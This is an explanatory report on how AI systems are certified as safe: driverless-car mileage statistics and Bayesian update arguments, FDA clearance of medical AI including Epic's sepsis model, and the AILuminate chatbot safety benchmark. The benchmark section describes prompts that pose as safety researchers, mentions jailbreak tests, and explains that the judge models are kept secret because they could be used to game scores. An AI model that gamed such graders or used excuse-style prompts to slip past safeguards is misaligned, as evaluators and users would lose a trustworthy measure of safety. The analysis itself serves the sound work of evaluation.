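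Deaths alone are still too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Waymo's main figures don't separate deaths from serious injuries, and the national rate is a poor guide to city streets because it includes freeways and country roads. Some of the results for single cities also rest on very few crashes. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two there, and a taxi no safer than they are would have roughly a 15% chance of having none. Waymo's nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected thirteen, are also too few to establish a difference.

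### Which car drove the miles?

In its headline figures, Waymo attributes all 271 million miles to "the Waymo Driver", without saying how many software releases or hardware generations those miles cover. The system keeps changing, and in July 2026 Waymo was adapting its sixth generation to another car model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist still on board.

Pooling crash data across software versions makes the average rate more precise but less informative about the version on the road today. If Waymo released new software every month, each release would drive about 17 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 65 injury crashes, and Waymo would have about 12 at its usual rate. A release with the human rate of injury crashes would therefore stand out quickly. But a release with ten times Waymo's usual rate of serious crashes would still have about a 15% chance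 of finishing its month without one.

Trends have the same weakness. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over from the software. They found the models promising for planning tests, but in the 2020 paper Zhao and colleagues warn against using them to decide whether a car is safe. A falling trend doesn't mean every update is an improvement, and a forecast for the newest version is based entirely on the behaviour of older ones. If the latest change made the car much worse, the forecast would stay the same until the next failure.

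Disengagement counts also depend on the safety driver. A nervous driver takes over when there is no danger, while one who has come to trust the car may miss a real hazard. A company can also easily lower its count by telling its drivers to intervene less.

### Starting from a belief

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about a car except its miles. No company would put a car on the road without some reason to think it safe, and conservative Bayesian inference is a way to include that reason in the calculation. Strigini, Bishop, Zhao and others have developed it in a series of papers.

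In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and updates it as test miles accumulate. Hardly anyone has grounds for such a detailed prior. When the data include few or no deaths, details the assessor made up for convenience can determine the result.

The conservative version requires less information from the assessor. The assessor states an engineering goal, such as a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, and how confident they are that the car already meets it. They also state the lowest rate any car could achieve, which is above zero because tyres and engines sometimes fail even if the software is perfect. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim the company wants to make.

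Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the hundredfold goal, and the company wants to claim that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If nobody has died, the least favourable prior assigns 90% probability to the car only just meeting the goal and 10% to it being barely more dangerous than a human driver, because that kind of unsafe car takes the most driving to detect.

The odds that the car is good therefore start at 9 to 1. A 95% confidence level means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. If p is the human death rate per mile and ε the engineering goal, n miles without a death multiply the odds by about e^((p − ε)n). Setting this equal to 2.11 gives

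n = ln 2.11 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and the whole reduction comes from the prior belief. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence that the car meets the goal would need 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's 95% also describes how often a bad car would pass the test, while the 95% here is the probability that this particular car is good.

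Zhao and colleagues would base 90% confidence on a simple safety system, separate from the machine-learned driver, that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The assessor would ask what fraction of systems verified this way later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This is reasonable if the simple system can prevent the accidents in question, but less convincing if avoiding them depends on recognising a cyclist, which is a task for the machine-learned driver. In a December 2025 mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers who revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem acknowledged that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence one could justify beforehand.

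After a death, the method can require many more test miles than its rivals. To show a rate of about 0.4 per 100 million miles after one death, an assessor with the 90% belief needs 3.9 billion miles, whereas one who starts with a flat prior needs 1.15 billion. This is because a single death is very surprising if the car is nearly perfect and much less so if it is mediocre. The stated belief allows for a nearly perfect car, so the least favourable prior can put probability on that possibility, which makes the death stronger evidence that the car is mediocre.

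Relying on logs that only count failures can also be unsafe. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either allows the car's plan or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

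### Carrying the evidence across an update

Suppose the company has driven version A for 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough for the claim above, and then releases version B. Engineers believe B is at least as safe as A, but they aren't certain. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to this case by adding one number, the assessor's confidence that B is at least as safe as A.

With 99% confidence, the least favourable prior has three possibilities. In the first, both versions just meet the engineering goal. In the second, both are about as dangerous as a human driver. In the third, A is almost perfect but the update has made B about as dangerous as a human driver. The table shows their probabilities before any driving, after A's miles, and after B drives another 19 million miles without a death.

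| Possibility | Before driving | After 69 million miles by A | After 19 million more by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both meet the goal | 89% | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| A and B both miss the safety claim | 10% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| A is almost perfect, B misses the claim | 1% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

A's clean record over 69 million miles is evidence against the second possibility, because a dangerous A would probably have killed somebody in that distance. But an almost perfect A, as in the third possibility, would also have had a clean record, so those miles don't reduce the 1% doubt about the update. B has to drive 19 million miles of its own before confidence in the claim returns to 95%.

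If the engineers had been certain that B was no worse than A, A's miles would have counted in full and B could have gone straight onto the road. If they had been only 80% confident, B would have needed about 170 million miles. This is more than A needed from scratch, because the assessor started out 90% confident that A met a very demanding goal, but would be only 80% confident that B was no worse than A.

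The formula also implies a ceiling. A longer record for A can eliminate the second possibility but not the third, so the most that A's record alone can deliver is the first possibility's share of the other two. With a 1% doubt, that ceiling is about 99%, and 93 million miles by A would be enough to approve B untested. With a 20% doubt it is about 78%. For the 95% claim in this example, the break-even point is a doubt of 4.5%. Beyond that, no amount of driving by the old version can certify the new one. (An extremely long record for A even starts to hurt B slightly, since it suggests that A is the almost perfect car of the third possibility, but this hardly matters before billions of miles.)

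This seems the most useful result in the literature for anyone extending a certificate, because it shows that, after a certain point, another million miles on the old version helps less than a better argument that the update did no harm. Such an argument might come from simulation, from re-running old test cases, or from limits on how the network can change during retraining. Zhao and colleagues note that regulators already accept informal versions of it, such as "substantial equivalence" for medical devices. But nobody has yet found a reliable way to quantify confidence that an update to a neural network did no harm, and the result is very sensitive to the difference between 99% and 95% confidence.

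A company could also limit the harm while it gathers evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. The assessor works out a cautious lower limit on the chance of operating without failure for a fixed period ahead, rather than claiming a low death rate for all time. The company starts with a small deployment and uses each period of safe driving to justify a larger one. The first passengers still take a risk that nobody has measured well, but the small deployment exposes fewer people to it.

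### A certificate for the braking network

Driving on the road tests the whole car, while Levy and Perl's certificate can test a single neural network inside it, using a failure limit and a range of inputs that are both publicly fixed.

Levy and Perl illustrate this with an automatic emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. They borrow aviation's one-in-a-billion limit and divide it among three disturbances, taking account of how often the car meets each one: glare, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. The developer samples images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, makes random variations of each, and uses RoMA to estimate how often a variation changes the network's answer. A companion tool, gRoMA, averages the estimates across images and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample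 average is likely to stray from the true one. The network passes if the total stays within the limit.

Levy and Perl call their demonstration a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate or sample size. They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size needed for aviation's limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence. For a margin of t, the developer needs ln(100)/(2t²) images. With t at one in a billion, that is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the network makes no errors. A computer that checked a million images a second would take about 73,000 years. The demonstration therefore can't lead to a certificate at aviation's limit this way, though the method might work for a much looser limit.

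The test also samples only images that the network classifies correctly, so it doesn't count pedestrians the network misses in clear weather. A network could be very stable under glare and scratches and still miss one pedestrian in a hundred.

RoMA's formal guarantee depends on the assumption that the network's confidence scores follow a normal curve. The tool checks statistically whether the curve fits and, if it doesn't, rescales the data and tries again. Levy and Perl report that the assumption holds reliably for image classifiers. It often fails for language models whose prompts contain random typing errors, even after rescaling, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

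In one such case RoMA's estimates still came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer, and within 1% on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Those are good results when the network fails on several percent of variations, but when the limit is one in a billion, an error of 0.17 points is more than a million times the limit.

If the fit fails, Levy and Perl would let the developer narrow the range of disturbances until the data fit, certify that part, and flag the rest as uncertified. This is honest as long as everyone reads the flag. But the operating conditions then depend partly on where the mathematics works, not just on what the car will meet on the road.

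The certificate also covers only random disturbances. Levy and Perl follow aviation in treating failures as natural accidents and explicitly exclude deliberate attacks. An attacker can search for the one pattern of stickers that hides a pedestrian, so a network that fails on only a tiny share of all possible variations might still fail every time the attacker wants it to. Levy and Perl concede that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness even without an attacker.

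Their rule for updates is simpler than Zhao and colleagues'. After any material change, the developer samples the new version against the same limit and range, without relying on results from the old one, so the rule avoids the class claim. The test runs automatically and needs only the network's outputs, so retesting could require few resources if the limit is loose enough.

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The forum adopted two texts, a UN Regulation for approving vehicles and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. A manufacturer must show that its system poses no "unreasonable risk", so an authority has to make a judgement as well as check results.

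GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, lists what the technical regulation requires. The manufacturer must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, so that each method can make up for some of the others' weaknesses. Simulation can produce thousands of rare emergencies, but only as realistically as its designers can model them. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, covering how it finds and controls risks, and document a safety case that the car can handle the entire driving task. After deployment, it must monitor its cars and report on them.

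This resembles what Waymo says it already does. The company describes its crash figures as a retrospective check and uses a safety case to decide whether the system is ready for the road. For deaths, it has little choice, because the fatality figures only become informative after the cars have carried passengers for years.

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but cautioned against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology. After a drafting session in spring 2026, the list of matters for further work still included system updates and thresholds, and how to carry out in-service monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

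## Medical AI: clearance by comparison with an earlier device

Most medical AI products in the United States reached the market because they resembled an earlier product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a new device if its maker shows "substantial equivalence" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 691 AI devices on the FDA's list from 1995 to 2023, of which 668 came through 510(k).

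Zhao and colleagues asked how confident an assessor can be that version B of a driverless car is at least as safe as version A. The FDA faces much the same question in every 510(k) review, often about two products from different companies.

### How the comparison works

Suppose a company has trained a neural network to spot collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It finds a cleared device that does the same job and names it as the predicate. The FDA checks that the two devices have the same intended use, then compares their technology. Separately trained networks nearly always differ, so the FDA asks whether the difference raises new kinds of safety questions. If it doesn't, the company submits test results to show that its device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. These results usually come from running the network on stored X-rays with known diagnoses.

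If no suitable predicate exists, the company has to take a more demanding route. De Novo review is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. A device that passes De Novo review can serve as a predicate for later devices.

The case for 510(k) is mostly practical. A company that has improved the cable on a heart monitor can show that the new cable works and need not repeat years of clinical research. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days of review time, half its target for premarket approval. Full trials for every modest improvement would be expensive and might lead small companies to drop some improvements, which would also harm patients. The argument is strongest when engineers can identify the part that changed and explain what it does, as with FIDO's "derivative" certificates for face-matching software.

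Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that many AI devices enter the market with little or no clinical evaluation, because 510(k) doesn't require prospective testing on people.

### Chains of predicates

A cleared device can itself become a predicate. If B is equivalent to A, and C is equivalent to B, the FDA can clear C without anyone comparing it with A.

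Suppose each new device may detect up to two percentage points fewer cases than its predicate, a difference a reviewer might reasonably consider negligible. If the first device detects 95% of cases, the tenth one after it could detect only 75%, even though every device passed its comparison. Statisticians worry about the same effect, which they call biocreep, when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. The two-point margin is invented, but small tests can miss differences of that size even if nobody intends to allow them. In a test with 150 sick patients, a device that truly detects 86% of cases has roughly a one-in-ten chance of detecting 90% or more.

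The purpose can also change along a chain of clearances. One program might measure a spot that a radiologist has marked on a scan, the next might find the spots by itself, and a third might set the order in which the radiologist reads patients' scans. An error by the first program gives a wrong measurement, while an error by the third could delay the reading of an urgent scan.

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traced the chains of predicates, the earlier devices used for comparison, behind AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of these AI devices originated from devices without AI. The AI's task changed frequently along the chain, especially in radiology. Only a few recalls might have involved the AI components, so the study shows how harm could arise more than it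 shows that much harm has occurred.

Newer clearances look similar. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 155 AI devices that went through 510(k) in 2024. They had 141 different main predicates, 50 of which contained no AI. Of the 155 devices, 126 relied on only one predicate each. Fourteen predicates supported more than one of that year's devices, typically about 1.4 years after their own clearance. At that pace, a chain could add five generations in seven years, leaving little time to find problems in one generation before the next builds on it.

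### What the makers tested

A long chain would matter less if every new device were thoroughly tested. In *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) summarise their 2021 review of the public documents for 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between January 2015 and December 2020. For 126 of them, the only evaluation was retrospective, using data collected before the device was deployed. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, which follows the device as clinicians use it.

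A retrospective test can show whether software reads X-rays correctly, but not whether doctors will start to rely on a tool meant as a second opinion, or ignore it because it interrupts them too often.

The public documents reported tests at more than one site for only 37 of the 130 devices, and eight of those were tested at just two. Four devices were tested at a single site, and the documents for the other 89 didn't give the number of sites. The documents for 59 devices left out the sample size, and the median among the rest was 300. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but a hospital choosing a product has only the public documents.

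To see how much the site matters, Wu and colleagues trained the same kind of network to detect collapsed lungs at each of three hospitals, in Maryland, California and Massachusetts. They tested each model on patients from all three, and each was substantially less accurate on patients from the other two hospitals than on patients from its own.

Wu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Among the Massachusetts hospital's patients, the local model's AUC differed by 0.024 between white and Black patients. For the two models from elsewhere, the differences were 0.043 and 0.109. Wu and colleagues attribute the variation between sites to differences between their patients. Hospitals can also differ in their X-ray machines and in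 how staff label images, and an experiment with three models can't separate these causes. Whatever the cause, the three models performed differently even though they came from one design family and differed only in their training data.

Evidence that AI devices help patients is rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* searched trial registries and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. It could link 34 to a registered prospective trial, and only three to a study of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

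### Few recalls, and what they miss

Defenders of 510(k) can reply that few of these devices have been recalled. Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched all 950 AI devices on the FDA's list against its recall database in November 2024. They found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled, and estimated that 92% of devices go five years without a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found recalls for 43 (4.8%) of 903 devices authorised by the end of August 2024.

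Both studies examined whether devices with less clinical evidence had more problems. Lee, Kramer and colleagues classified each device by whether the FDA's summary reported no validation, a retrospective study or a prospective trial. After adjustment for medical specialty, year of clearance and type of company, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without any reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Recalls were more strongly associated with the manufacturer being publicly traded, with odds 5.9 times as high.

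In Ren and colleagues' raw figures, makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study, 2.6% of devices with one, and 7.2% of devices with no information about a study. But most of that difference disappeared in a model that adjusted for more than 30 other variables. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. Missing information about a study raised the estimated rate of recalls by 39%, with a 95% interval from a 16% reduction to a 252% increase.

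Ren and colleagues found a much stronger association with hardware. Makers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. Lee, Kramer and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference. Clinical validation may well reduce recalls, but the two studies together don't establish by how much. Some of the recalls also have little to do with AI.

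Lee, Kramer and colleagues also report that 43% of the 182 recalls in their data came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall.

Recalls are a poor measure of accuracy because they happen only after somebody notices a fault. If a model that used to miss one cancer in ten now misses one in seven, no individual doctor is likely to see the change. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture this kind of gradual decline, because the decline isn't a reportable event.

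### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems' sepsis model, the best-known medical AI tool to have performed worse than expected in new hospitals, never went through 510(k). Epic, the dominant American supplier of health-records software, released the model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. STAT's *Epic’s AI shows need for stronger oversight* (2022) reports that the model had no FDA review or third-party testing before release.

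The model gave each patient a regularly updated score from 0 to 100, based on their records. Epic built it from 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations. Epic's internal documents reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short*.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it flagged had not received antibiotics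 in time, so staff would have had to evaluate about 38 alerted patients for each one they might otherwise have treated late.

Tech Brew (2021) reports Epic's objection that the researchers had skipped the validation and tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. Epic had also trained the model to predict when doctors would bill for treating sepsis, while the researchers identified sepsis by clinical criteria. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

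A later study at the same hospital shows how much the model's score depends on timing. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) scored the model three times on 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, each time ignoring everything after a certain point in the patient's stay.

| Scores counted up to | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
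|---|---|---|---|
| discharge from hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| the patient meeting the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| the first test or treatment that suggests doctors suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model scored 0.87 when the whole hospital stay was included, which was better than Epic had claimed. It scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when only the period before doctors had acted was included. The score fell partly because the model used doctors' own decisions, such as prescribing antibiotics, as signs of sepsis, and partly because an earlier cut-off leaves any model with less data. The move to a new hospital can't explain the fall, because both scores came from the same model at the same hospital. Much of what looked like a failure to transfer was a problem of construct validity. The model could recognise patients whom doctors were already treating, but hospitals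 had bought it as an early warning.

University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes how researchers from Michigan and two other universities compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick people. An unchanged model could therefore become less accurate when a hospital opens a cancer ward. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites an analysis by STAT that found a significant fall in the model's predictive value over time. This drift happened without any update to the software, so a certificate tied to a version number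 wouldn't reflect it.

An FDA review might have exposed the model's use of billing data, but it might not have stopped the model. Epic had tested it on far more patients than the makers of most cleared devices had used, and at more sites than some of them. A reviewer who accepted other companies' retrospective results on 300 patients could easily have accepted Epic's.

### The second version

Epic started work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The new version uses an international clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients.

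Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the updated sepsis model at four health systems on 227,091 patient encounters (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They used the scores the model produced after each system had put it into service. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

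| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had reacted. The results may still be somewhat circular, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that then help classify the patient as a sepsis case. The overall rate of sepsis didn't rise after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

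A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. Because the same score means different things at different hospitals, no single threshold could certify the product for all of them. All four systems had tuned the model first, so the study does not cover hospitals that use it without tuning. It also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a standard blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

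Epic told the researchers that by August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one. Some competitors now seek FDA clearance. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that a sepsis tool from Bayesian Health has obtained it.

### Approving changes in advance

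Tuning and retraining can improve a model, but clearance covers one fixed version of a product. A company that significantly improved its AI device used to have to apply again. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* found eight AI products for detecting or prioritising disease whose makers had reapplied to the FDA for this reason by June 2022.

The FDA now offers an alternative called the predetermined change control plan. In its original application, the company describes the changes it plans to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The agency proposed the idea in 2019 and issued final guidance in December 2024. The current version dates from August 2025.

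A plan has three parts. A description of modifications lists what the company may change, such as retraining the network on scans from more hospitals. A modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain and test, and fixes the acceptance criteria in advance. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. An update that doesn't meet the criteria can't be released under the plan.

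*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, for example, describes an update to Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The update was made under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The updated version had to meet the original's statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients, respectively, whom it classifies correctly). No patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The company also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients.

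*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan is not blanket permission for a device to keep learning by itself, for new intended uses or for unrestricted replacement of the model. If the makers of Fibresolve wanted it to diagnose lung cancer, they would have to go back to the FDA.

Neither Lee, Kramer and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues counted how many devices have such a plan, so it is unclear what share of the more than 1,500 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2026 have one.

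### Likeness and limits

Both 510(k) and change control plans extend earlier approval to a system that the FDA hasn't assessed from scratch. 510(k) relies on the new device's resemblance to its predecessor, while a change control plan requires that the change fall within agreed limits and that the changed system pass an agreed test.

Resemblance to an earlier device is weak evidence for an AI device, because two networks with the same purpose can fail on different people if different companies trained them on different patients, as the three collapsed-lung models suggest. In practice, the FDA's confidence in a new AI device has to come mainly from the device's own test results. The predicate sets the standard to meet, which may be sensible if the test is large and varied and the predicate was good. A test on 300 stored scans from an unknown number of hospitals does not guarantee either condition.

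A change control plan handles long chains better. If every update has to meet the original targets, performance can fall to those targets but, apart from sampling error, no lower, however many updates follow. However, this protects only the performance that the targets cover. Fibresolve's plan compares subgroups with the previous version, so performance for a small group of patients could still fall slightly with each update while the overall figures met the targets.

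Frequent updates also give a company more chances to pass by luck. If each inadequate update has a 5% chance of passing, a company that submits ten has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. A regulator could ask for fresh test data each time, or limit the number of attempts.

Neither route fixes a badly chosen measure. If Epic's first model had come with a change control plan that required a certain AUC for predicting bills, Epic could have improved that figure year after year without warning doctors any earlier. The EU's AI Act also requires no new assessment for changes that a provider defined in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition has to be.

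Testing updates doesn't help either when the software stays the same but the patients change. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses monitoring for this kind of drift after release. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest a stricter option, in which the FDA would grant clearance that lapses unless the company supplies confirming data by a deadline. That would keep much of the speed of 510(k), but it would use the first patients to find out whether the device works.

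## Safety grades for language models: the AILuminate benchmark

AILuminate grades chatbots on how often they give harmful answers to harmful requests. MLCommons, a nonprofit industry association that began with benchmarks of computing speed, launched it in December 2024. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that MLCommons designed the test with international partners such as the AI Verify Foundation, which develops AI testing tools. Like the FDA's 510(k) route, AILuminate mostly judges a product by comparing it with existing ones, but its grades have no legal force of their own.

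### From answers to a grade

The AILuminate benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Five involve physical harm, such as violent crime, suicide and indiscriminate weapons, and five involve other kinds of harm, such as defamation and hate. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings. For each category, a written standard separates acceptable answers from violations. For example, a chatbot may explain what nerve gas is but may not help anyone make it.

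Three suppliers wrote most of the prompts. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can practise on one set. A tenth of it is freely available, and the rest is available on request. MLCommons keeps the other set secret and uses it for official grades. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate one who knows a little about AI safety and offers an excuse, such as being a safety researcher. The benchmark does not include prompts that imitate an expert attacker.

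A group of language models checks whether each answer violates the standard. MLCommons trained some of these models on answers that three people had each labelled, using the majority label. It keeps the details of the models secret because a developer could otherwise use the same models to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score, even if the chatbot isn't perfectly safe. It also designed the models to miss as few violations as possible, which makes them wrongly flag more acceptable answers.

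A chatbot's score is the percentage of its answers that the judges flag. MLCommons turns scores into grades by comparing them with a reference system, whose score is the second-lowest among models with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

The table shows the cut-offs. The figures for weapons come from MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* and *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*.

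| Grade | Violations compared with the reference | Weapons, English | Weapons, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | (fixed limit) | up to 0.1% | up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | up to half as many | up to 12.2% | up to 15.1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 12.2–36.6% | 15.1–45.2% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 36.6–73.2% | 45.2–90.3% |
| Poor | at least 3 times as many | from 73.2% | from 90.3% |

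These cut-offs imply that the judges flagged the reference system on 24.4% of the English weapons prompts and 30.1% of the French ones. A chatbot can therefore violate the standard on a third of the English weapons prompts and still be graded "Good" in that category. If it did so on 40% of the prompts in both languages, it would be "Fair" in English and "Good" in French. A violation does not have to include usable instructions, and the judges overcount violations, but a "Good" grade does not mean that a chatbot hardly ever helps with weapons.

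The overall grade pools all 12,000 answers, so the average can hide a severe weakness in one category. A chatbot that violated the standard on every weapons prompt and on no others would have an overall violation rate of 8.3%. It would be graded Good under the overall cut-offs that MLCommons later used in its jailbreak tests, where Good runs from 7.7% to 23.1%. Readers would see the problem if they checked the separate grades for each hazard.

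### Judge error in a worked example

Suppose a chatbot answers the 1,000 official weapons prompts in English and the judges flag 150 answers. Its score is 15%, and 15 / 24.4 = 0.61, so its grade for weapons is Good. With 122 flags, the grade would have been Very Good.

Now suppose the judges miss 5% of real violations and wrongly flag 8% of acceptable answers. (Both rates are invented for illustration.) If v is the true share of violations, then

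0.95v + 0.08(1 − v) = 0.15,

which gives v = 8.0%. The same correction lowers the reference from 24.4% to 18.9%. The true ratio is therefore about 0.43, and the chatbot deserved Very Good.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the grades largely avoid this problem because the reference system's score has the same bias. That helps but doesn't remove the error, because false alarms add to both scores and move their ratio towards 1. This makes good chatbots look worse than they are and bad ones look better. With the same judges, a chatbot that truly violated the standard on 60% of prompts would get a ratio of 2.5 and a grade of Fair, although its true ratio would be 3.2, which is Poor.

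False alarms matter even more for the top grade, Excellent, because it uses a fixed limit. With these judges, a flawless chatbot would score 8%. To earn the grade, it would need judges that wrongly flag no more than one acceptable answer in a thousand. No chatbot has earned it so far, and it is impossible to tell from the grades alone how much of this is due to the chatbots and how much to the judges.

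If the prompts are independent, the random choice of prompts gives a score of 15% a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. Ghosh and colleagues consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They warn that a result's margin of error can span several grades and widens as chatbots get worse.

### What the published grades cover

MLCommons lists two current versions in its overview of the benchmark, Safety v1.0 and a draft Jailbreak v0.5. It announced the French test as v1.1 (MLCommons, 2025), but the French reports are still labelled v1.0.

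MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives safety grades to 15 systems tested in English. Four received Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. The systems include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers have long since replaced with newer models.

Two models from the French company Mistral each appear twice in the list, graded Fair on their own and Good with a filter that checks their output. The grade therefore applies to the whole system, including its filters and instructions, and a company that installs either model without the filter gets a system graded Fair.

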